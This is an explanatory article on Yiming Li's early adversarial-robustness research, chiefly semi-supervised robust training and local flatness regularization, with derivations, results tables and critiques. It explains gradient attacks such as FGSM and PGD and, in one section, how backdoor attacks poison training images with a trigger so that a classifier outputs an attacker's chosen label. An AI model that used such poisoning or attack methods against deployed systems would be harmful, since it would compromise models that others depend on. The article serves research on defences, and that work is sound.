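# Yiming Li's early work on adversarial robustness: semi-supervised robust training and the move to backdoor research

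## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and the papers in question

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep classifying inputs correctly after someone has made small, deliberate changes to them. It grew into a research field in the 2010s, when researchers found that image classifiers with excellent test scores misclassify altered images that people cannot tell apart from the originals. Yiming Li worked on the problem as a doctoral student in Shu-Tao Xia's group at Tsinghua Shenzhen International Graduate School, before turning mainly to backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model during training. Li's main paper on robustness, *Toward Adversarial Robustness via Semi-supervised Robust Training* (SRT, March 2020), treats accuracy and stability as separate training goals and uses unlabelled images to improve stability.

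### Adversarial examples and how attackers find them

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph measures 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a classifier receives it as a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. If an attacker can change each number in a picture of a cat by at most 0.031 (about 8/255, or eight of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file), a red value of 0.500 may end up anywhere between 0.469 and 0.531. A person would hardly notice, but the classifier's output may change from "cat" to "truck".

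Papers write ε for the size limit. The set of all versions of an image x that respect it is the perturbed neighbourhood:

B(x, ε) = { x′ : every value of x′ lies within ε of the same value in x }

An adversarial example is a member of this set that the trained model misclassifies, and the unmodified original is called a benign example. Even if pixels can take only whole brightness levels, the neighbourhood of a single CIFAR-10 image can contain 17 to the power of 3,072 pictures, a number with about 3,780 digits. That is too many to check one by one, so an attacker needs a method of searching for adversarial examples.

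The usual guide is the gradient. During training, a loss function L (typically cross-entropy) measures how little probability the model gives to the correct class, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to bring L down. An attacker leaves the weights alone and asks how L would respond to a change in each pixel value. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) turns the answer into one step:

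x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of L with respect to x)

If the loss were linear near x, the most damaging perturbation would change every value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss, which depends only on the sign of the gradient. The loss would then rise by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Each change is imperceptible, but their effects add up because they all raise the loss. The sum has 3,072 terms. If they average 0.01, the predicted rise is 0.031 × 3,072 × 0.01, or about 0.95, which is enough to cut the probability of "cat" from 0.90 to roughly 0.35.

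The loss of a deep network is not a straight line, though, and a single long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short ones. As Song, Fan and colleagues set it out in *Regional Adversarial Training for Better Robust Generalization* (2021), the attack starts from a random point in the neighbourhood and then repeats one update:

x′(t+1) = Π( x′(t) + α · sign(gradient of L at x′(t)) )

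Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the neighbourhood back to its edge. With α = 0.01, a random start might move the red value from 0.500 to 0.512. If the gradient is positive, the value rises to 0.522. If it is positive again, the next step gives 0.532, which the projection reduces to the limit of 0.531. If the gradient then changes sign because the other 3,071 values have also changed, the value drops to 0.521. After some tens of rounds, the attacker keeps the final point.

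Both methods are white-box attacks because they need access to the model's internals to compute the gradient. In *Targeted Attack for Deep Hashing based Retrieval*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2020) credit Szegedy and colleagues with the original attack on image classifiers and list FGSM and then PGD as later attacks.

### Why a score under attack is only an upper limit

Adversarial accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a specified attack, and it can vary greatly with the attack. In *Adversarial Defense via Local Flatness Regularization*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) trained an ordinary classifier on MNIST, a set of 70,000 grey-scale handwritten digits. They set ε to 0.3, far higher than on CIFAR-10. Such a large ε is common for MNIST because its strokes are nearly pure black and white. The model classified 99.30% of benign test digits correctly,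 but only 33.69% under FGSM and 2.04% under PGD with 40 steps of 0.01. Of the 10,000 test digits, it therefore classified at least 3,165 correctly under FGSM but not under PGD.

A successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, but a failed one proves very little, because an image is robust only if the model classifies every point in its neighbourhood correctly, and PGD checks only a few dozen. Accuracy under any one attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, which may be much lower. The gap can be especially wide under gradient masking, where adversarial examples still exist but the gradients are no longer useful for finding them. A guaranteed lower bound requires a mathematical proof that covers the whole neighbourhood.

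### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to train on the attacker's images. In the form that Madry and colleagues gave it in 2018, adversarial training (AT) solves a problem with two layers:

minimise over weights θ: the average, over training images xᵢ with labels yᵢ, of [ maximum over x′ in B(xᵢ, ε) of L(f(x′; θ), yᵢ) ]

To find the inner maximum, which is the attacker's task, the training program freezes the weights and searches for the version of each image that gives the current model the highest loss. It then takes the defender's step, the outer minimum, by changing the weights to reduce the loss on those versions. The program repeats the search on each new batch because the updated model has different weak points.

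As Song and colleagues note, the inner maximum has no closed-form solution for a deep network, and PGD is the usual approximation. With 40 PGD steps, as in the MNIST experiments of Xu and colleagues, every weight update needs 40 additional gradient computations. The model also trains against the worst images PGD can find, which may not be the worst that exist.

Still, adversarial training has a large effect. In the same MNIST experiments, an adversarially trained model kept 95.37% accuracy under PGD, compared with 2.04% for the ordinary model. A momentum version of FGSM, with the same ε and number of steps, reduced the adversarially trained model's accuracy to 94.17%, so the PGD figure overstated its robustness by at least 1.2 percentage points.

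A more persistent weakness is that robustness on the training images carries over poorly to new ones. Song and colleagues attribute this partly to training with a single worst point per image, and they cite theoretical work showing that robust classification can need considerably more data than ordinary classification. Labelled data is expensive, which is a reason to use unlabelled images as well.

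### Unlabelled images as a source of robustness

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on labelled examples and, usually, many more unlabelled ones. In ordinary classification, the unlabelled examples have to help the model find the right classes. Robustness may not require this, because labelled data alone may already give a classifier that is accurate but not stable. A model can be trained to give stable predictions around a natural image without a label for that image.

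*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which appeared the year before SRT, made this argument in theory and in practice. It proves that, in a simple statistical model with Gaussian data, unlabelled examples allow high robust accuracy with no more labels than high ordinary accuracy requires. Its practical method, robust self-training, trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, uses it to predict labels for the unlabelled ones, and then applies a robust training method to both sets. With 500,000 extra unlabelled images for CIFAR-10, robust self-training beat the best earlier robust accuracies by more than five percentage points.

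*Revisiting Semi-supervised Adversarial Robustness via Noise-aware Online Robust Distillation* (2024) describes the two-stage design as the pipeline of the early studies. It reports that later methods, which learn robust features before using labels, reached over 85% of the robustness of fully supervised training on CIFAR-10 with labels for 1% to 10% of the images. SRT belongs to the early period, but its stability term doesn't use guessed labels. The term compares the model's prediction on a perturbed image with its prediction on the benign one.

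### Backdoors

Unlike the attacks described so far, which target an honestly trained model at test time, a backdoor attack begins earlier. In an example from *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), the attacker takes a small fraction of the training images, adds a red square to each and changes their labels to "dog". A model trained on the altered set classifies an ordinary photograph of a horse correctly, but predicts "dog" when the red square is added. The square is the trigger, and "dog" is the target label. Gu and colleagues introduced this design in 2017 with BadNets. *DeBackdoor* (2025) attributes its success to the model learning the trigger as a strong feature of the target class.

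Attackers want such a model to have normal accuracy on benign images, so that a routine test doesn't reveal the attack. They also want a high attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of triggered images from other classes that the model assigns to the target label.

*Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes adversarial attackers, who optimise a perturbation against a trained model, from backdoor attackers, who choose a plain, non-optimised pattern in advance and make it effective by influencing the weights during training. *Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), points out that an adversarial attacker must query the model, often many times, but needs no control over its training, while a backdoor attacker needs some control over training but no special access afterwards. Attackers can plausibly gain that control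 because many developers download datasets, rent computing platforms or adopt models that somebody else has trained.

### The papers and the people

Several researchers publish as Yiming Li, and a search by name alone mixes them up. This one earned a doctorate at Tsinghua's Shenzhen school and later held a post at Zhejiang University. The bibliography dblp lists him as *Yiming Li 0004*, separate from namesakes at Wuhan, Shanghai Jiao Tong, Nanjing and elsewhere. He is most likely to be confused with a vision and robotics researcher who earned a doctorate at New York University and whose profile, *Yiming Li*, is also on a Tsinghua website. The dblp entry dates the Tsinghua doctorate to 2013, presumably a mistake for 2023, the year that Ecosyste.ms' *awesome backdoor resources* gives for the dissertation.

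Li's first papers, from 2019, dealt with decision trees, random forests and clustering. The security work started that autumn with local flatness regularization (LFR), a defence that penalises steep loss gradients around training images. A month later, *Visual Privacy Protection via Mapping Distortion* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2019) presented a way to alter images and labels so that a leaked dataset misleads whoever reads it but still trains a usable model. Of the 2020 papers, the one on hashing presents an adversarial attack on image and video search, and the one on triggers studies what happens to a backdoor when the trigger moves or changes its look.

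| First version | Paper | Li's place among the authors | Later publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Xu and colleagues, LFR | Second; equal first author with Jia Xu | International Conference on Image Processing, 2020 |
| November 2019 | Li and colleagues, mapping distortion | Equal contributor with Peidong Liu; second at first, then first | International Conference on Acoustics, Speech and Signal Processing, 2021 |
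| 16 March 2020 | SRT | First of seven | *Pattern Recognition* 124, 2022 |
| April 2020 | Li and colleagues, backdoor triggers | First of six | None in dblp under this title |
| April 2020 | Bai and colleagues, deep hashing | Third of seven; one of three equal contributors | European Conference on Computer Vision, 2020 |
| July 2020 | Li and colleagues, backdoor survey | First of five | *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems*, 2024 |
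| September 2021 | Song and colleagues, regional adversarial training | Fifth of seven | *International Journal of Computer Vision*, 2024 |

Li did the SRT work during an internship at Tencent AI Lab. The corresponding authors were Xia and Baoyuan Wu, who gave the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, as an affiliation on the trigger paper. The other authors were Yan Feng, Yanbo Fan, Yong Jiang and Zhifeng Li. The journal version has a new title, *Semi-supervised robust training with generalized perturbed neighborhood* (2022). Xia's staff page at Tsinghua Shenzhen International Graduate School, *Shu-Tao Xia*, leaves Wu out of its author list. However, dblp and the citation that Li, Wu and colleagues supply with their code, in *Semi supervised Robust Training*, both list Wu second, so the omission looks like a clerical error.

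Li's work on robustness and backdoors overlapped. The trigger paper followed SRT within about six weeks, and all six of its authors except Tongqing Zhai had also co-written SRT. Of the eight preprints that dblp lists for 2020, five concern backdoors, two adversarial examples and one decision trees. Li continued to publish on robustness, with regional adversarial training in 2021 and the journal version of SRT in 2022, but by then these papers were the smaller part of Li's output. The dissertation, which Li (2023) summarised in *Poisoning-Based Backdoor Attacks in Computer Vision*, is about backdoors. Any claim that the earlier subject led to the later one is an inference from these dates, the shared co-authors and the recurring definitions, rather than from any account by Li of the change.

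## Semi-supervised robust training: the method, the proof and the results

Adversarial training penalises a model in the same way whether it misclassifies the original image or classifies it correctly but gets it wrong after a small perturbation. In *Toward Adversarial Robustness via Semi-supervised Robust Training*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2020) measure these two errors separately and train the model to minimise their weighted sum.

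### Three risks and a bound

Let C(x) be the class that the model predicts for an image x, and y the true label. For a single image, each of three risks is either 0 or 1:

- Standard risk R_stand(x) is 1 if C(x) ≠ y.
- Robust risk R_rob(x) is 1 if some x′ in the perturbed neighbourhood has C(x′) ≠ C(x).
- Adversarial risk R_adv(x) is 1 if some x′ in the perturbed neighbourhood has C(x′) ≠ y.

The risks of a model are the averages of these values over all images. Li and colleagues prove that for any one image

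R_adv(x) = R_stand(x) + (1 − R_stand(x)) · R_rob(x)

There are two cases. If the model misclassifies x, then R_adv(x) is 1, because x belongs to its own neighbourhood. The right-hand side is 1 + 0, whatever the robust risk. If the model classifies x correctly, then C(x) = y, so a neighbour that differs from C(x) also differs from y, and the other way round. Adversarial and robust risk are then equal, and the right-hand side is 0 + R_rob(x). Since the factor (1 − R_stand) is never more than 1, it follows that

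R_adv ≤ R_stand + R_rob

and this inequality survives averaging.

Suppose a model classifies ten images and gets two wrong. An attacker can change the prediction on three of the eight correct images and one of the two wrong ones. Standard risk is 2/10 = 0.2, robust risk is (3 + 1)/10 = 0.4, and adversarial risk is (2 + 3)/10 = 0.5. The bound is the sum of standard and robust risk, 0.6. It exceeds the adversarial risk by 0.1 because it counts the image that is both wrong and unstable twice. The exact identity holds only for individual images. Applied to the averages, it gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52 instead of 0.5, because unstable predictions are more common among the wrong images than among the correct ones.

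The paper's main theorem is that the minimum adversarial risk over all weights is no higher than the minimum of R_stand + R_rob. This follows directly because the weights that minimise the sum have an adversarial risk no larger than that sum, though they may not minimise adversarial risk.

### What was already known

Zhang, Xing and colleagues had already split adversarial risk into two parts in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). They call it robust error, and their defence, TRADES, starts from the equation "robust error = natural error + boundary error". Boundary error is the share of images that the model classifies correctly but that lie within reach of a decision boundary. In the ten-image example, natural error is 0.2 and boundary error is 0.3, so robust error is 0.5. For a single image, boundary error is the product (1 − R_stand) · R_rob in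 the identity.

Boundary error counts only correct predictions that an attacker can flip, while robust risk also counts wrong ones. This makes the bound looser, but it means that robust risk, unlike boundary error, can be computed for unlabelled images, because it requires only comparing the model's predictions on the original and attacked images.

This step also predates 2020. The loss that TRADES minimises in practice compares the predictions on a perturbed image and the original, and Zhang and colleagues remark that this term can use unlabelled data. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, gave the bound R_stand + R_rob and noted that its second term needs no labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, proved a version that also accounts for the finite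 labelled sample. Their loss on unlabelled images is the same as SRT's. Li and colleagues cite TRADES and Uesato and colleagues, but not Zhai and colleagues. They also write that the "intrinsic reason" why unlabelled data helps is "still not well answered", although both 2019 papers had offered the label-free stability term as an answer.

All of these methods draw on virtual adversarial training, which Miyato and colleagues published in 2018. It penalises changes in a model's output when an image, labelled or not, is slightly perturbed. It was designed to improve accuracy on ordinary images, and it approximates the worst perturbation in a single step. Zhai and colleagues found that one step is not enough for robustness. With 10,000 CIFAR-10 labels, their method reached 42.48% accuracy under PGD when it searched for perturbations in seven steps, and 2.27% when it used one.

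What Li and colleagues add is a simpler treatment of labelled images, a more general neighbourhood, and tests on rotations and mixed attacks.

### The training objective

Robust training (RT) minimises R_stand + λ · R_rob on labelled images, where λ sets the weight of stability. SRT adds unlabelled images to the second term. The risks jump between 0 and 1 and so have no useful gradient, which is why Li and colleagues replace them with cross-entropy L:

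minimise over weights w: the average of L(f(x), y) over labelled images + λ × the average, over all images, of [ maximum over x′ in the neighbourhood of L(f(x′), C(x)) ]

As in adversarial training, the method alternates between an attack step and a weight update. The attack step uses PGD to search among the neighbours of each image x for the x′ where the model assigns the lowest probability to C(x), the class it currently predicts for x. The update then adjusts the weights to lower both averages.

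Suppose the model labels an unlabelled photograph "truck", and PGD finds a neighbour for which the probability of "truck" is only 0.2. The second term for that image is −ln 0.2, about 1.61, and the update raises the neighbour's probability of "truck". Labelled images go through the same procedure, and their labels are used only in the first term. Zhai and colleagues instead apply ordinary adversarial training to the labelled images, so the model is also trained to predict the true labels on the perturbed versions.

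### A neighbourhood for rotations as well as pixels

The proof never uses the fact that perturbations are small changes in brightness. It needs only a set that contains x. Li and colleagues therefore define the neighbourhood through an arbitrary transformation T with parameters θ:

N(x) = { T(x; θ) : dist(T(x; θ), x) ≤ ε }

For pixel changes, θ is a list of 3,072 small numbers, T(x; θ) = x + θ, and the distance is the largest absolute change. This gives the usual perturbed neighbourhood. For rotations, θ is an angle, T rotates the picture, and the distance is the size of the angle. Shifts by a few pixels are handled the same way. The bound holds in every case because setting θ to zero leaves x unchanged, so x is always in the set.

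A rotated picture usually lies far outside the pixel neighbourhood. Turning a photograph by ten degrees moves edges, so pixel values can change by much more than 0.031 even though a person sees the same object. Training a defence on pixel changes therefore does not necessarily protect against rotations, and the defences trained this way in the experiments did not withstand them.

### Where the theory is weak

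A classifier that labels every image "cat" has a robust risk of zero. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, its standard and adversarial risks are both 0.9. Only the first term of the objective, R_stand, penalizes this solution, so λ can't be set arbitrarily high. The SRT model that Li and colleagues trained for pixel attacks with λ = 1 has a standard risk of 0.215 and, judging by its accuracy under PGD, a robust risk of at least 0.298. For any λ above about 2.3, the constant classifier would have a lower R_stand + λ · R_rob than this model. Zhang and colleagues show the same conflict between accuracy and robustness with a toy problem in which labels alternate along a line. The most accurate classifier has an adversarial risk of 1, while a constant one has 0.5.

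The stability term also reinforces the model's mistakes. In the ten-image example, training could make the model's prediction stable on the one image that is both wrong and flippable. The bound would fall from 0.6 to 0.5, but adversarial risk would stay at 0.5 because the model would now be wrong on that image's whole neighbourhood. If the SRT model is as accurate on its 40,000 unlabelled training images as on the test set, the term pulls it towards a wrong class on about 8,600 of them.

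Experiments by Uesato and colleagues suggest that wrong labels do less harm than one might expect. They trained on guessed labels of varying quality and found that adversarial accuracy barely changed as the share of wrong guesses rose from 7% to 23%. Even with 48% wrong, their method beat purely supervised training by 6.3 percentage points. They argue that the unlabelled images mainly help to make the model smooth, and that a wrong class works almost as well as the right one for this purpose. SRT has a further safeguard because its targets can change during training. If the model's prediction on a benign image becomes correct, the target does too.

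The guarantee also depends on the weight λ. When λ is at least 1, the 0/1 objective is an upper bound on adversarial risk. Li and colleagues use λ = 0.2 for rotations and shifts, so the objective must be multiplied by five to give a bound. For the ten images, the objective is 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.28, which is below the true adversarial risk of 0.5. Multiplying by five gives 1.4, which is uninformative because risk can't exceed 1. Even at λ = 1, the training loss can understate the worst case, because PGD may not find it. The theorem shows why the objective is sensible, but the main evidence for SRT is experimental.

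### Results against pixel changes

For CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues kept the labels of 10,000 training images and hid those of the other 40,000. Supervised methods used only the labeled images, which explains why the scores are low by the standards of the field. TRADES reaches 40.20% under PGD here, compared with 56.61% in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, who used the same type of network but all 50,000 labels.

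The comparison includes two semi-supervised methods besides SRT: unsupervised adversarial training (UAT), from Uesato and colleagues, and robust self-training (RST), the two-stage method of *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. UAT has two forms, which can be combined. The online-target form penalises the difference between the current model's output probabilities on an image and on its worst neighbour. SRT is similar but uses only the top class as its target. The fixed-target form assigns guessed labels in advance, as RST does. The main difference from RST is that UAT then applies ordinary adversarial training, while RST uses the TRADES loss.

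| Method | Unlabelled images | Benign accuracy (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD (%) | Carlini–Wagner attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | None | 77.17 | 50.35 | 37.37 | 33.42 |
| TRADES | None | 76.23 | 51.98 | 40.20 | 36.09 |
| UAT | 40,000 | 78.45 | 56.35 | 44.96 | 40.03 |
| RST | 40,000 | 79.99 | 59.55 | 48.38 | 42.99 |
| SRT | 40,000 | 78.46 | 59.34 | 48.66 | 43.33 |

The unlabelled images clearly help. SRT beats RST by only 0.28 percentage points under PGD (28 of the 10,000 test images), and RST is 1.53 points better on benign images. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 runs, adversarial accuracy varied by ±0.07 to ±1.17 points, depending on the weight of the stability term, so the two methods are best regarded as tied. SRT has a larger lead under two attacks that change a few pixels by a lot, scoring 16.99% against RST's 13.78% under one and 18.80% against 13.42% under the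 other. On MNIST, SRT scores 96.60% under PGD, compared with 96.14% for UAT and 95.47% for RST.

SRT's tie with RST is still a better result than the earlier papers suggested. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* tested a version of virtual adversarial training, which like SRT uses the current model's predictions as targets, and found RST 3 to 6 points more accurate. Uesato and colleagues found that fixed targets beat online ones on CIFAR-10 when unlabelled images were plentiful. The UAT baseline may also have been hard to tune. Li and colleagues report that UAT barely learned on CIFAR-10 with the recommended weight of 6 on its unlabelled term, so they lowered the weight to 1.

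A second experiment compares RT and SRT directly, under PGD with 20 smaller steps.

| λ | RT, benign (%) | SRT, benign (%) | RT, PGD (%) | SRT, PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 83.24 | 83.83 | 31.91 | 34.94 |
| 0.4 | 81.05 | 82.28 | 36.01 | 41.84 |
| 0.6 | 79.93 | 81.03 | 37.73 | 44.60 |
| 0.8 | 78.37 | 80.23 | 37.91 | 47.24 |

A larger λ increases robustness but lowers benign accuracy, as Li and colleagues intended. The gain from the unlabelled images also grows with λ, from 3 points to more than 9. RT alone levels off at about 38%, which is about the same as ordinary adversarial training and below TRADES. Splitting the risk in two therefore helps little by itself on CIFAR-10, but it makes it possible to train on the unlabelled images.

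### Results against rotations and shifts

The spatial tests allow rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels. One attack picks a random combination of the two. The stronger attack, GridAdv, tries all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts on every image. The competing methods are Worst-of-k, which trains on the most damaging of several random transformations, and KLR, which penalises the difference between the predicted probabilities for an image and for its transformed version, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

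| Method on CIFAR-10 | Unlabelled images | Benign accuracy (%) | Random (%) | GridAdv (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 80.63 | 8.82 | 0.09 |
| AT on pixel changes | None | 65.59 | 4.92 | 0.22 |
| Worst-of-k | None | 82.02 | 70.92 | 54.80 |
| KLR | None | 85.40 | 72.77 | 56.28 |
| RT, λ = 0.25 | None | 85.59 | 67.95 | 45.93 |
| SRT, λ = 0.2 | 40,000 | 88.87 | 78.99 | 64.83 |

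SRT scores 8.55 points higher than KLR, but it also trained on 40,000 unlabelled images that KLR didn't use. Those images account for the whole lead, since the best RT result, 45.93%, is more than ten points below KLR. KLR could have used them too, because a penalty on the difference between two predictions needs no labels. The table doesn't show which method would then score higher.

Li and colleagues chose λ = 0.2 after comparing four values under the same attacks. The choice matters little, since the weakest of the four still scores 62.73% under GridAdv. A larger λ steadily reduced benign accuracy in the pixel experiments but not in the spatial ones, and every spatial defence in the table is more accurate on benign images than ordinary training. Li and colleagues suggest that rotated and shifted copies act as extra training data.

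The MNIST figures are inconsistent. In the main comparison, the ordinarily trained model has 97.19% benign accuracy, 14.01% under random transformations and 0.00% under GridAdv. In the appendix, a row with the same name and benign accuracy has 71.00% and 40.49%, respectively, under the same transformations. The main comparison also gives 5.12% for a grid of shifts alone. The full grid includes those shifts, so the same model can't score above 5.12% on it, and the appendix row is probably wrong. The SRT rows agree in both places, at 92.12% under GridAdv against 86.08% for KLR, so the error affects only the undefended baseline.

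### Combined attacks and a faster version

An attacker can also combine pixel changes with spatial ones, such as rotation. Li and colleagues build two such attacks. PGD+ first finds a pixel perturbation and then searches for the worst rotation and shift, while GridAdv+ works in the opposite order. Both do far more damage than a pixel or spatial attack alone. Models trained against only one type of attack fail quickly against the other. On CIFAR-10, for example, the accuracy of the spatial defences falls to zero under PGD at a small fraction of the usual ε.

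The corresponding defence, SRT+, trains on images that have undergone a pixel attack and then a spatial one. It withstands both combinations better than AT+, which combines adversarial training with Worst-of-k. On MNIST it leads by more than 7 points under PGD+ and more than 10 under GridAdv+. SRT+ also beats two earlier strategies by Tramèr and Boneh, who trained either on every type of perturbation separately or on the worst single type for each image. As before, part of the advantage may come from the unlabelled images. The attacks are also greedy, fixing the first change before looking for the second, so a joint search could find more damaging combinations.

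SRT is slow because PGD has to perturb all 50,000 images in every pass. On one GeForce GTX 1080 graphics card, the pixel version took 2,916 minutes to train, against 895 for adversarial training on the labelled images alone. Fast SRT uses two shortcuts from Wong, Rice and Kolter. The learning rate rises and then falls, which reduces the number of passes, and a single FGSM step from a random starting point replaces PGD. Training time drops to 257 minutes. Accuracy under PGD falls from 48.66% to 44.93%, still well above the supervised methods, and benign accuracy rises from 78.46% to 82.27%. The spatial version uses only the learning-rate shortcut. It trains in 855 minutes instead of 1,573 and loses almost no accuracy, reaching 64.81% under GridAdv.

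### The journal version and later methods

The title of the 2022 journal version, *Semi-supervised robust training with generalized perturbed neighborhood*, now includes the general neighbourhood. In the abstract, Li and colleagues keep the bound, the label-free extension and the claim of joint robustness to pixel and spatial changes. They add that they hope the work will help researchers understand "universal model robustness" and the potential of unlabelled samples. The code they released with the paper includes trained models for both settings, so others can run PGD and GridAdv against them without repeating the training.

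Later semi-supervised defences have changed other parts of training as well as the loss. *Revisiting Semi-supervised Adversarial Robustness via Noise-aware Online Robust Distillation* (2024) brings newer semi-supervised techniques into adversarial training and can build on networks already pretrained for robustness. SRT has no pretraining stage and uses labels for a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training set, at least twice the share that the pretraining methods use.

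*Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-Supervised Data* (Zhang et al., 2025) introduces WSCAT, which differs even more from SRT because it targets the features a network learns. It uses ideas from information theory to generate adversarial examples that break the link between labels and fragile features. Both methods perturb labelled and unlabelled images, but SRT constrains only the final prediction, so a network can satisfy it with any internal features that give a stable prediction.

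## The claim that robust models have flat decision surfaces

Li's first defence, LFR, came five months before SRT. In the LFR paper, Xu and colleagues argue that an image is easy to attack when the loss surface around it is steep, so they train the model to flatten that surface. Li and colleagues later used similar surface plots to explain why SRT works. Both papers conclude that a robust model's surface is flat around each image.

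### Flatness as a bound on the loss

The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value. Xu and colleagues add up the absolute values of these rates, which gives the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, and define local flatness as the largest such sum anywhere in the perturbed neighbourhood:

γ(x, ε) = maximum over x′ in B(x, ε) of ‖gradient of L at x′‖₁

Despite the name, a high γ means a steep surface. Their first theorem is that, for every x′ in the neighbourhood,

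L(x′) ≤ L(x) + ε · γ(x, ε)

The proof uses the straight line from x to x′, which lies entirely inside the neighbourhood. The total change in loss is the average, along this line, of the gradient multiplied by the displacement x′ − x. No pixel value changes by more than ε, so this product is at most ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. That norm never exceeds γ, so the change in loss is at most ε · γ.

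A cross-entropy loss below ln 2, or about 0.693, means that the correct class has more than half of the probability. If a digit has a loss of 0.05 and ε is 0.3, any γ below (0.693 − 0.05) / 0.3, or about 2.14, rules out adversarial examples. In practice, nobody can compute γ exactly for a deep network. LFR searches for the steepest point and may miss it, which would underestimate γ, so it cannot guarantee that there are none.

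The training objective adds γ to the ordinary loss:

minimise over weights θ: the average, over training images, of [ L(x, y) + λ · maximum over x′ in B(x, ε) of ‖gradient of L at x′‖₁ ]

Like adversarial training, LFR alternates an inner search with a weight update. However, its update lowers the loss at the benign image and the gradient at the perturbed point, whereas adversarial training lowers the loss at the perturbed point. If λ equaled ε, the objective would be the upper bound from the theorem. Xu and colleagues use λ = 0.02 with ε = 0.3, which makes λ one-fifteenth of the value in the bound, so the theorem motivates the penalty but doesn't guarantee the result.

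### How far the theorems reach

Xu and colleagues also present adversarial training as a special case of LFR "under certain conditions", but the conditions are narrow. An FGSM step raises a linear loss by ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient at x, so training on FGSM examples is equivalent to minimising L(x) + ε · ‖gradient of L at x‖₁, up to terms of order ε². This is LFR with λ = ε and a search neighbourhood of size zero, because it uses only the gradient at the benign image. The proof doesn't cover PGD training, which the paper uses as a baseline.

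The ε² terms are also too large to ignore at ε = 0.3. If the loss were linear, PGD could do no better than FGSM, but it is far more effective against the ordinary MNIST model in the same paper.

Xu and colleagues also claim that robustness under the ℓ∞ norm, which LFR uses to limit the largest change to any single value, implies robustness under any other norm. That is true only if ε is the same number for each norm. A perturbation with a straight-line length (ℓ2 norm) of 0.3 can't change any value by more than 0.3, so it lies inside the ℓ∞ neighbourhood of the same size. But researchers normally choose a separate ε for each norm. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys CIFAR-10 tests that use 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2. The ℓ2 limit allows a single value to change by 0.5, about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit.

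On MNIST, the SRT model that Li and colleagues trained against ℓ∞ perturbations keeps 96.60% accuracy under PGD but only 5.81% under the point-wise attack, which changes a few pixels by large amounts.

### The MNIST results and the case against linearity

Xu and colleagues compare LFR with adversarial training, TRADES and local linearization regularization (LLR), which Qin and colleagues published in 2019. LLR penalises the difference between the actual loss near an image and the loss that the gradient at the image predicts. One of the attacks used in the comparison, DDNA, looks for a perturbation with a small ℓ2 norm.

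| Accuracy on MNIST (%) | AT | TRADES | LLR | LFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign images | 99.52 | 99.49 | 99.62 | 99.47 |
| FGSM | 97.26 | 97.54 | 97.94 | 98.14 |
| PGD, 40 steps | 95.37 | 95.71 | 95.63 | 96.82 |
| Momentum FGSM | 94.17 | 94.79 | 94.60 | 96.01 |
| DDNA | 94.05 | 95.91 | 93.95 | 96.89 |

LFR leads under all four attacks, and under PGD its margin over TRADES is 1.11 percentage points. However, MNIST is the only dataset in the paper, and Xu and colleagues tried several values of λ for LFR but kept the other methods at their published settings.

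They then argue that flatness, not linearity, matters for defence. Their evidence is plots of the LFR model's loss around two randomly chosen digits, which look "flat rather than linear" although the model is robust. Two digits are very few, and the two properties are also less distinct than the argument requires. By the theorem's reasoning, neither the actual change in loss nor the change predicted from the gradient at x can exceed ε · γ in size. They therefore differ by at most 2 · ε · γ, so a very flat surface is also close to linear. But a linear surface can be steep, and FGSM would easily defeat a model with such a surface. This supports flatness as the more useful target, but it doesn't show that LLR works for the wrong reason.

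The choice of attacks is a bigger problem, because all four follow the gradient of the loss, which LFR trains the model to keep small. *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2019) shows that such tests can be badly misleading. The paper tests defensive distillation, in which a network learns from another network's output probabilities. On MNIST, the distilled model scored 97.1% under PGD with 30 steps but 0.0% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses the raw class scores instead of the cross-entropy loss. PGD failed because the cross-entropy gradients had nearly vanished, a problem known as gradient masking.

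Small gradients in LFR may reflect either robustness or masking. If the gradients are small throughout the neighbourhood, the theorem implies that the model is robust. But they may be small only at the points the training search reached, and large elsewhere. A gradient-free attack would help distinguish the two cases, but Xu and colleagues didn't run one.

### How the surface plots are made

Both papers take their plotting method from Yu and colleagues. It starts from an image x and two directions, α and β, each of which is a list of changes to all the pixel values. A program evaluates the model at the points x + i·α + j·β on a grid and plots the decision value at each one:

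D = score of the correct class − highest score of any other class

The model classifies inputs correctly where D is positive and incorrectly where D is negative. The decision boundary is the set of points where D is zero.

In Xu and colleagues' plots, the ordinary model's surface has sharp peaks and steep slopes, and D soon turns negative, while the LFR model's surface has a broad plateau on which D stays positive. Li and colleagues describe the same contrast between ordinary training and SRT on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and write that the plateau "explains the adversarial robustness of SRT". They add that the model trained on rotations and shifts has a more rugged surface than the one trained on pixel changes.

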